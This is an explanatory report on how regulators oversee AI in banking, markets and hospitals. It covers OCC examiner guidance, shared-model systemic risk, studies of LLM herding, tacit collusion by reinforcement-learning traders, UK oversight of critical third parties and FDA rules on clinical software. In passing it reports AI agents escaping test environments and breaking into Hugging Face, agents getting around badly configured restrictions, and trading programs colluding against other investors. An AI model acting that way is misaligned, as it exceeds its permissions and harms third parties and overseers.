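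By October the questions had become more specific. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. By asking about Chinese technology, an examiner can find out whether a bank runs a model that does not go through pre-release testing in Washington, such as GLM-5.2, and what the bank uses it for.

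The umbrella group for state bank supervisors published its own guide for examiners in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide includes questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for sorting the AI uses that examiners find. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so SR 26-2 would have been of little use to them even without the footnote. The guide gives examiners of small state banks a starting point, but as with the federal documents, they "may" use it and do not have to.

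### The bank answers for its vendor

Most banks buy generative AI from vendors rather than train their own. Officials from four federal agencies said at a 2024 symposium that a bank is still responsible for how it uses technology supplied by others, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). If a bank's chatbot gives a customer false information about a fee, forwarding the complaint to the developer does not end the bank's responsibility.

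SR 26-2 describes what this responsibility involves for conventional models. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still expect the bank to understand how the product works, have someone validate it and keep checking the results. This is manageable for a credit score, because the bank can compare the scores with years of its own loans. It is much harder for a frontier model, whose developer is unlikely to show a bank the training data or explain every update.

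A bank can test the product itself with a few hundred questions from its own files to which staff already know the answers, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. It can also keep a second supplier or a manual process ready. Tolomia reports that banks must show examiners how they would stop using a vendor whose system had been compromised. Examiners also ask whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards similar to the bank's own.

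A large bank can write such demands into a contract, but a community bank with forty employees mostly accepts the vendor's standard terms. The community bank can't afford to do much testing itself, so it would benefit most from a government tester's findings on the underlying model. However, CAISI shares its findings privately with the developer.

### The OCC's framework

On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It was the first federal guide to how examiners should review banks' use of AI, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). The OCC discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April footnote left out.

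The OCC tells examiners to treat AI risks as part of existing risk categories, not as a separate one. A wrong answer from a lending assistant, for example, is a credit or compliance risk, and the bank should manage it as such. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit, into six "pillars". The table applies each pillar to an AI agent that pays a bank's suppliers. The questions in the last column are illustrations, not the OCC's wording.

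| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can it pay a supplier that the bank has never used before? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | Could the bank get the money back? |
| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Who approves a payment above the limit? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Which manager answers for its mistakes? |
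| Resilience | How the bank detects and contains a failure and keeps working | Can staff switch it off and pay the bills by hand? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test the switch? |

Only a few of these questions concern the underlying model. Most concern decisions that the bank makes after it has bought the product.

The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, so that banks and examiners can focus on the uses that could do the most damage. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank could consider, including how much a decision matters to customers and to the bank's finances, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, what it has permission to do, how sensitive its data are and which other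 systems depend on it. A bank may classify each use before it begins and again after any material change. Because the tiers apply to uses, the same model can be in a low tier in marketing and a high one in lending.

Uses with more serious consequences may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The second arrangement is useful only if the person has a practical chance to stop an action, which they may not have if a payment is final within seconds. This will be a pressing issue at JPMorgan Chase, which according to Tolomia planned to introduce agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

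### A payment agent and a drafting assistant

In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Suppose a bank lets a simple program pay any invoice below $20,000 that matches an order on file. A criminal gets into the supplier list and changes several account numbers. Overnight, the program follows its rules correctly and pays 300 invoices, worth up to $6 million, into the criminal's accounts. Now suppose an advanced language model invents a sales figure in a memo for the bank's strategy team. An analyst spots the mistake or, at worst, some colleagues read a wrong number, but no money leaves the bank.

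A test of the two products outside the bank would probably rank the language model as the more dangerous. It can write code and may contain some knowledge of dangerous chemistry, so a government tester would have plenty to measure. The payment program may not contain a trained network, and CAISI would have no reason to look at it. Its danger comes from conditions inside the bank: the $20,000 limit, the lack of a second approver, the overnight running and the poorly protected supplier list.

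The ranking can also change without any change to the model. If the bank connects the drafting assistant to its payment system, the assistant becomes at least as dangerous as the program, though the model's pre-release test results stay the same. The OCC's method deals with this by having the bank classify the use again after a material change, but the bank has to notice the change. An employee who starts pasting the assistant's drafts into letters to customers has turned an internal use into an external one, and probably will not report it.

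SR 26-2 would not have helped with either product. Its footnote excludes the drafting assistant because it is generative and the payment program because it is an agent. The definition of a model also leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. Until November a national bank had no federal guidance specifically on these two products, which is a good argument for the OCC's framework.

The OCC's principle would let a bank classify risk by consequences, autonomy and oversight "rather than" by technical sophistication, but this works only as long as the limits on a system hold. Unlike a program with fixed rules, a highly capable agent might find a way around a badly configured restriction, and OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face. Sophistication therefore affects whether "limited to internal drafting" is true. Pre-release testers can study how skilled a model is at getting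 past restrictions and how readily it tries, which few banks could do alone. An examiner would ideally have both the testers' findings and the bank's list of permissions.

### If a bank ignores the advice

An examiner who finds a payment agent without an off switch cannot cite the bank for breaking the framework. The OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile also prohibits OCC examiners from issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must correct a weakness, merely because the bank has not followed guidance. Examiners may still mention guidance as an example of sound practice.

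That basis became harder to establish in late August, when the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from "process and documentation concerns". When the agencies proposed the change in 2025, they argued that supervisors' time is best spent on practices likely to do material harm to a bank's financial condition. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents large banks, quoted that passage in a letter to the OCC. Under a policy described in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may still take action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank.

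The idea behind this is sensible, since examiners can waste a bank's time on missing paperwork. But with AI, much of what an examiner can see before anything goes wrong is process and documentation, such as the inventory, the list of permissions and the record of the last shutdown test. In the example above, the missing second approver is a gap in the bank's process until the theft happens. Even then, an examiner might struggle to show that the gap was material at JPMorgan, where a $6 million loss would be hardly noticeable, though it would be serious for a small bank.

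Examiners have a stronger basis to object when an AI system affects customers' legal rights. Morrison Foerster notes the OCC's position that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. An examiner can therefore object under existing law, without any guidance on AI. For instance, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons. A generative model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and a bank that sends it out may have broken the law, however small the loan.

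Banks may follow the framework more closely than they have to. Schroeder notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not legally binding. Banks know that examiners will return, and the framework's sixteen published components make a convenient checklist, whatever the OCC intended. The framework will probably have the most influence at banks with large compliance departments and the least at banks where staff have no time to read it.

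### Flexibility or rules

Banks' trade groups argue that strict or outdated expectations also carry risks. The Bank Policy Institute, as quoted by PYMNTS, complained that supervision "often discourages, rather than incentivizes, responsible AI innovation", because examiners sometimes apply old compliance standards to new tools. It asked regulators to consider "the risks of not innovating". For example, if criminals use AI to imitate a customer's voice, a bank that must spend a year validating its AI defence remains exposed during that time. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) says the existing framework is well placed to deal with AI, but wants banks and examiners to have a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect.

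Vice Chair Bowman has taken a similar position to the industry's, arguing in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). Few people would disagree about a tool that tidies up meeting notes. The difficulty is that, for now, banks themselves decide which uses are low-risk.

Critics object mainly to the lack of a replacement for SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules designed for statistical models were slowing down thoughtful use of language models, and that the OCC was right to remove them. But it argues that leaving nothing in their place is dangerous, because examiners will keep asking questions while banks guess at the right answers. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* counters that the agencies left generative AI out because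 it changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners can use existing tools without new rules.

The argument from speed is convincing for technical details. A rule that prescribed a particular test for language models in 2024 would be useless now. The argument is less convincing for basic questions, such as what an agent has permission to do, who can stop it and whether anyone has tried to stop it. Examiners were asking these questions in June, the OCC repeated them in November, and they would have been good questions about the payment program in 2011. A short binding rule for systems that can move money or refuse a customer credit could require banks to answer them but let banks choose their methods. It would also give the Consumer Bankers Association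 some of the clarity it wants. However, it would create extra work for small banks and some disputes over which systems it covers.

In April the agencies promised to ask the public about these matters "in the near future", through a request for information on model risk with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Tolomia still described the request as planned in early July, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The OCC says it will update its framework regularly in response to feedback, but that framework guides only its own examiners. Any common approach would need the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to take part, and the request was supposed to be the first step towards one.

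## Many financial firms relying on the same models

Bank examiners look at one bank at a time. A bank can answer all their questions well and still be at risk because many other banks use the same model, which its own records would not show. Firms that share a model can make the same error, sell the same shares or lose the same service at the same time. This can create systemic risk, the danger that many firms fail at once and damage the wider economy. A pre-release test cannot show how many firms will depend on a model, because none of them has bought it yet.

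### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten firms each use an AI model with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. On average, that would happen once in about twenty million times the age of the universe. If all ten firms use the same model, and any failure affects them all at once, the chance is 1%, or about once every hundred days.

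The firms may also buy from ten different vendors that all build on one underlying model. In this intermediate case, about half of each firm's risk comes from the shared model and half from its vendor's own software.

| | Ten independent models | Ten vendors, one underlying model | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
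| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |

A supervisor who only counted failures would see no difference between the three cases over the long run, and the shared model would even have the fewest days with any failure. But customers can use another bank's card when one bank's payment system fails, which they can't do if all ten fail at once. Changing vendors helps less than a bank might expect, because it only halves the chance of a joint failure, from the figure in the last column to the one in the middle column.

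Besides breakdowns such as outages, markets face the risk that models which are working normally all make the same decision. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes how similar training data could lead agents to sell at the same moment and drive the price down. It also found a lack of studies on how large numbers of these agents affect a market, so most of the evidence comes from small simulations.

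### Do language models follow the crowd?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Seven months later, two Federal Reserve staff economists published results that suggested the opposite.

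In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment that had tested 32 financial professionals. They count a trader as herding only if the trader ignores private information and follows the majority of earlier trades.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader privately receives a signal, either white, which suggests the asset is worth 100, or blue, which suggests 0. The signal is right 70% of the time. After seeing the price and the earlier trades, the trader states whether to buy, sell or do nothing for each colour. One trader at a time then acts, and a market maker adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee gave the same written instructions to four language models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

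In this version, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals. In results Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026, people followed their own signals in 46% of decisions and the models did so in 61%. People herded in about 5% of decisions, and the models never did. When the models traded the same way regardless of their signal, they traded against the crowd.

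The second version adds an 85% chance that there is no news, in which case the asset is worth 50. Traders who receive a signal know there is news, but the market maker doesn't. The price therefore reacts too slowly to their trades, and following the crowd can be profitable. People herded in about 6% of decisions. The models still never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions. They followed their own signals 97% of the time.

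One of Claude's decisions shows why. After four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Claude calculated that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But it ignored what the four purchases implied about other traders' signals. With that evidence included, the asset was worth an average of 96 on white and 83 on blue, so a trader should have bought at 62 on either signal.

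The AI traders acted less independently when Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decisions. They herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15. A trading firm would presumably give its system similar guidance, so the models' behavior without it is a poor predictor of how they would behave when used by a firm.

The models were sometimes illogical too. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they bought on bad news and sold on good in 25% of decisions, probably because they had absorbed the usual meaning of the colours from human writing. Models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, so using models from several companies may not protect a market from such errors.

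The experiment is also a limited guide to what happens when firms share a model. Each trader received a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals often made different trades. In a real market, fifty funds may give the same company report to the same model, and if it misreads the report, all fifty may sell. Economists use the term "spurious herding" for traders acting alike because they have the same information, rather than because they copy one another. Hansen and Lee mention this problem but leave the effects of many firms using one model for other researchers to study. Those effects could be serious even if no model used information about other traders' actions.

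### What the 2026 simulations add

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to the case of a shared model. Its simulated market for a single asset contains a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and AI traders that all run on the same model. The researchers ran it separately with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each time, they gradually replaced random traders with AI ones and measured the gap between the price and the asset's fundamental value. The gap shrank at every step for all three models. How far it shrank depended mainly on how strongly a model's orders responded to the gap.

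So traders that make similar estimates of value need not destabilise a market. If they all correctly estimate that a share is underpriced, they all buy it, and the price rises to its true value. But the AI traders were compared with random traders, which are easy to improve on, and the AI traders' estimates were accurate enough to move the price in the right direction. If they had shared a wrong estimate, their purchases would presumably have pushed the price away from its true value just as strongly.

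Other simulations gave more cause for concern. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that adding language models to a market makes a wide range of outcomes possible and that price bubbles are hard to predict. Models that tried to maximise their earnings could also make prices more volatile. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders behave in ways familiar from studies of human investors, but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. If many firms' models predicted a fall in prices, more of them might sell without delay than human investors would.

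*Dissecting AI Trading* also suggests a remedy, "cognitive guardrails" that regulators could have firms write into their models' instructions. This could work, given how much a few added lines changed behaviour in Hansen and Lee's experiment. But it would also make firms' systems more alike, so a badly worded guardrail could become a shared error.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Traders can also coordinate in ways that hurt everyone else without causing a crash. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs simpler than language models. These programs use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, observe the profit and repeat what worked.

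In each round of the simulation, a new asset goes on sale. Several programs know its true value, but random traders and a market maker do not. Other investors, such as funds that plan to hold the asset for a long time, react to the price but not to news. If a program places a large order on good news, the price rises and reveals the news, which reduces every program's profit. The programs would earn the most together if they all placed small orders, but each could gain for a round by placing a large order while the others kept theirs small.

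Each program keeps an estimate of how profitable every possible order is in each situation. After a trade it updates the estimate for the order it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimated value in the next round)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under ordinary competition. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

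When there is little random trading and many investors ignore news, the programs learn to use the last price as a signal. They keep their orders small if the price moved only moderately in response to the news, but if it moved sharply, they all trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the extra profit. Although the programs have no concept of punishment, this in effect punishes any of them that places a large order.

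When random trading is heavy, the price reveals too little for this to work, and the programs trade less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program estimates the profit from a large order at 10 and from a small one at 8, with α at 0.1 and future profits ignored. An unlucky loss of 30 on a large order lowers its estimate to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The program then rarely places large orders, so the low estimate goes uncorrected. A lucky gain of 50 would raise the estimate to 14, but the program would keep placing large orders, and their ordinary results would bring the estimate back down. Because only the underestimates last, the programs come to favour small orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

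In both cases other investors are worse off. The more the programs colluded, the less accurate prices became, and the harder it was to trade without moving them. Collusion was stronger when there were fewer informed traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of agreement or intent also makes the behaviour difficult for regulators to address, because American antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the trading programs have neither. A tester who examined one program alone would find only software that tries to make a profit.

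The simulation does not show that this is happening in real markets, where traders rarely know an asset's true value and firms change their programs often.

### A British committee asks for stress tests

The Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises financial policy, examined the risk of AI-driven market shocks in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. It accused the financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would put them under financial regulators' oversight. The committee can't impose any of this, as HFW's *AI in financial services* points out, but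 ministers and regulators normally have to respond to it in public.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the evidence suggested firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, though the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank agreed that stress tests were useful. It was working through scenarios of how AI might affect the economy and markets, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI traders might herd, and working with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents might pose to financial stability. Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test.

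The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage technology risks, and that it expected to make its first designations during the year. The FCA cited its contacts with industry, a "sandbox" in which firms can experiment with AI, and its 2024 explanation of how existing rules, including those on senior managers' responsibility, apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises all three replies and records no commitment by the FCA to a stress test.

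The committee's criticism was partly fair. The Bank had plenty of research under way, and Breeden's letter lists surveys, industry groups and round tables going back to 2022. But nearly all of this work was information-gathering, and the power to oversee suppliers had gone unused for more than a year.

Breeden's warnings became more pointed in a speech reported on 30 June by The Next Web (2026), in which the deputy governor argued that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress". The Bank was also researching "kill switches" for AI trading, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch is useful if one firm's agent goes wrong, but if thirty firms switched off the same agent in the same minute, the market could lose many of its buyers as well as its sellers. The Bank would therefore need to know who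 would still be trading.

### How the critical third parties regime works

Parliament created the regime in 2023 because banks had come to depend on a few technology companies that financial regulators could not supervise. The extent of this dependence became clear in October 2025, when a cloud infrastructure failure affected many financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

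The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and can designate any number. It considers whether a disruption to a supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. On 10 July 2026 the Treasury announced the first four designations in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They cover the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began three days later. The European Union had designated 19 companies under a similar law in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

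The Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the FCA jointly oversee the designated companies. They can demand information, assess how well a service would withstand a disruption, and make and enforce rules for the companies. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and preparing for a failure.

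These powers are stronger than AISI's because a designated company cannot decline to take part, but their scope is narrow. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) specifies that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms. The regime would apply if a cloud company's data centre failed and forty banks lost their AI assistants. But if the assistants stayed online and gave all forty banks the same wrong credit assessment, the regulators might have little basis for acting against the supplier, because the service would not have been interrupted.

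The first list also contains no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. By late 2026 the government had therefore met the committee's demand for cloud providers but not for these developers. The separate AI stress test does not appear to have taken place. Breeden confirms in the letter that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. To judge whether it would, officials would need to know how many firms use the provider's models for work they could not quickly do another way.

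### What a stress test could show

In an ordinary bank stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and each bank calculates its losses. The Bank of England also runs system-wide exploratory scenarios, which study how firms' reactions affect each other. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes one for private markets, in which the Bank examines how banks and other investors would respond to a shock.

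In an AI version, the Bank might tell ten funds that the model they all use to manage their holdings of a company's bonds has misread an announcement and recommends selling. Each fund might answer that it would sell £1 billion of bonds that day, which would look manageable on its own because buyers can normally absorb £3 billion a day. The Bank would add up the answers and find £10 billion of sales. It would then tell the funds how far the price would fall and ask what they would do next. Some might have to sell more because their lenders demanded cash, and the Bank would repeat the exercise until the sales stopped.

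A tester could find that the model sometimes misreads announcements, but could not predict the £10 billion sale from the model alone, because its size depends on how many funds use the model, how much they own, and whether a person approves the model's orders. The scenario could also be used to test remedies. If four of the funds had a person check large sales, the first day's sales might fall to £6 billion, still twice what buyers could absorb.

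To do this, the Bank would need a register of the models each firm uses, including the version, the task and the amount of money involved. It would also need to know whether the firm's backup runs on the same model as the system it replaces. A firm may not know this itself, because a vendor that builds on someone else's model can change it without telling customers. The Bank and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years, but a model's market share can change a lot between surveys. The fourth survey is due in 2026. In the US, examiners already ask individual banks what AI they use. If the agencies recorded the answers in a common format, they could begin to see which models many banks share.

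State testers could also check whether different models make the same mistakes. They see models from several developers, so they could give each model the same few thousand financial questions and record which questions it gets wrong. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, a bank gains little by keeping one as a backup for the other. This comparison would be a modest addition to existing tests, and few banks could do it as well as the testers. It would help banks only if the testers published the results.

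The Bank could begin such an exercise with trading, payments and large-scale lending, where errors made by many firms at once would do the most damage. Including every firm and every use from the start would take up small firms' time with forms about note-taking software that could never move a market.

### A warning to Congress

In a letter dated 23 September 2026, 26 US attorneys general told congressional leaders that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that New York's Letitia James led the group, which came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

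The banking press paid attention to the letter because it mentioned the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted it with the approach of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. However, the letter is mainly about AI agents that escaped from developers' test environments, starting with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It is not evidence that banks' models are herding or that a joint failure is close.

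The attorneys general wrote that outside researchers had found more than 1,200 OpenAI agents working together on complex projects as early as May. This is relevant to shared models because a bank that reviews a single agent's permissions would not learn from that review how a thousand agents behave together.

The attorneys general asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents with public findings, and a guarantee that federal law will not override state AI laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Public findings would be the most useful of these for banks that share a model. If one bank's assistant leaked files or approved false payments, the others could check their own systems before the same thing happened to them. At present they would depend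 on the developer, the vendor or the affected bank to tell them, and each has reasons to keep quiet.

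## AI tools inside hospitals

Hospitals share software as much as banks do, but some hospital software needs a regulator's permission before it can be sold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe medical device off the market and order its recall after sale, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do, but these powers apply only to software that counts as a device. Government testers do not cover most clinical AI, so whether the FDA treats a tool as a device often determines whether any public body examines it before doctors use it.

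### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some software for "clinical decision support" out of that definition. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
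- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists suitable drugs for a patient with asthma can meet all four criteria. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans is a device because it analyses images, and a consumer chatbot that recommends treatments fails the criteria because its user is not a health professional. An alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, may use only ordinary information from the patient's record, but the FDA still counts it as a device because it gives a specific warning and staff have little time to question it. People tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry.

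The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the previous version, from 2022, software that recommended one treatment instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA has not changed its reading of the law, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A company therefore doesn't need FDA clearance to sell software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays, or software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and a blood test. It does need clearance for software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

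Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation. But the FDA did not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is time-critical. The vendor makes these judgements first, and it has a commercial reason to decide that its product is exempt. The FDA also presented the revision as a measure for AI, but included no rules specific to AI. Generative models fit poorly with the requirement that a doctor can check the basis for a recommendation, because a model can cite a real guideline but have reached its recommendation another way.

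*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes it as unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

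Also on 6 January, the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on wellness products. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that the agency kept its policy of not regulating low-risk ones. Watches and other wearables that use optical sensors to estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose trends can qualify if they are non-invasive and pose no safety risk, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm. Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) adds that they must not give ongoing alerts for managing a disease. A patient may still show a doctor a month of readings from such a watch, though the FDA will not have reviewed their accuracy.

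### What clearance requires

Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through a process called 510(k). The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker does not usually have to show that patients do better with the product.

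If there is no older product to compare with, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA decides whether its controls give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness (quoted in Dark Daily). Prenosis took this route in April 2024 with the first authorised AI tool for sepsis, according to MedTech Dive. That created a category that later sepsis products could use. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared one from Bayesian Health through 510(k), 420 days after receiving the application.

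Under its clearance, staff may use the Bayesian Health device as an aid but not as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The company did not validate it for children, maternity patients, people within 90 minutes of surgery or unstabilised trauma patients, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. The hospital has to make sure the device isn't running on wards for these patients.

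A device can also change after it is cleared. The maker must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since 2022 US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its original application the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

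For example, a sepsis vendor might plan to retrain its model every year and release the new version only if, on records from five hospitals, it catches at least as many cases as the old one with no more false alarms. Extending the alarm to children would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The Bayesian Health device has no such plan, according to the database entry *K250680 Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. Even so, its maker is more tightly controlled than the developer of a frontier model, who can update the model after a CAISSI test without anyone's permission.

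### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. By 2021 it was running at hundreds of hospitals.

That year researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, using about 38,500 stays at the university's own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This number is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so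 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It is not the share of alerts that were right, which was much lower than 63%.

At the threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert for 83% of those without it (its specificity). About 7% of patients had sepsis. In 1,000 stays, that is 70 patients, of whom the model flags 0.33 × 70, or about 23, and misses 47. It also flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or about 158. Staff therefore have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

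Doctors had already begun treating many of the 23. The model caught only 7% of sepsis patients before their antibiotics were overdue, or about five people per 1,000 stays. The alarm had a real chance of helping only those five, and it also raised 158 false alarms.

Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before use and that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, better suited to a rapid response team than to ward staff. The low threshold explains some of the false alarms, although it was within the range Epic suggested. It does not explain the 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but even more missed cases. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity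 of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That association could have other causes, such as better nurse training in the same period.

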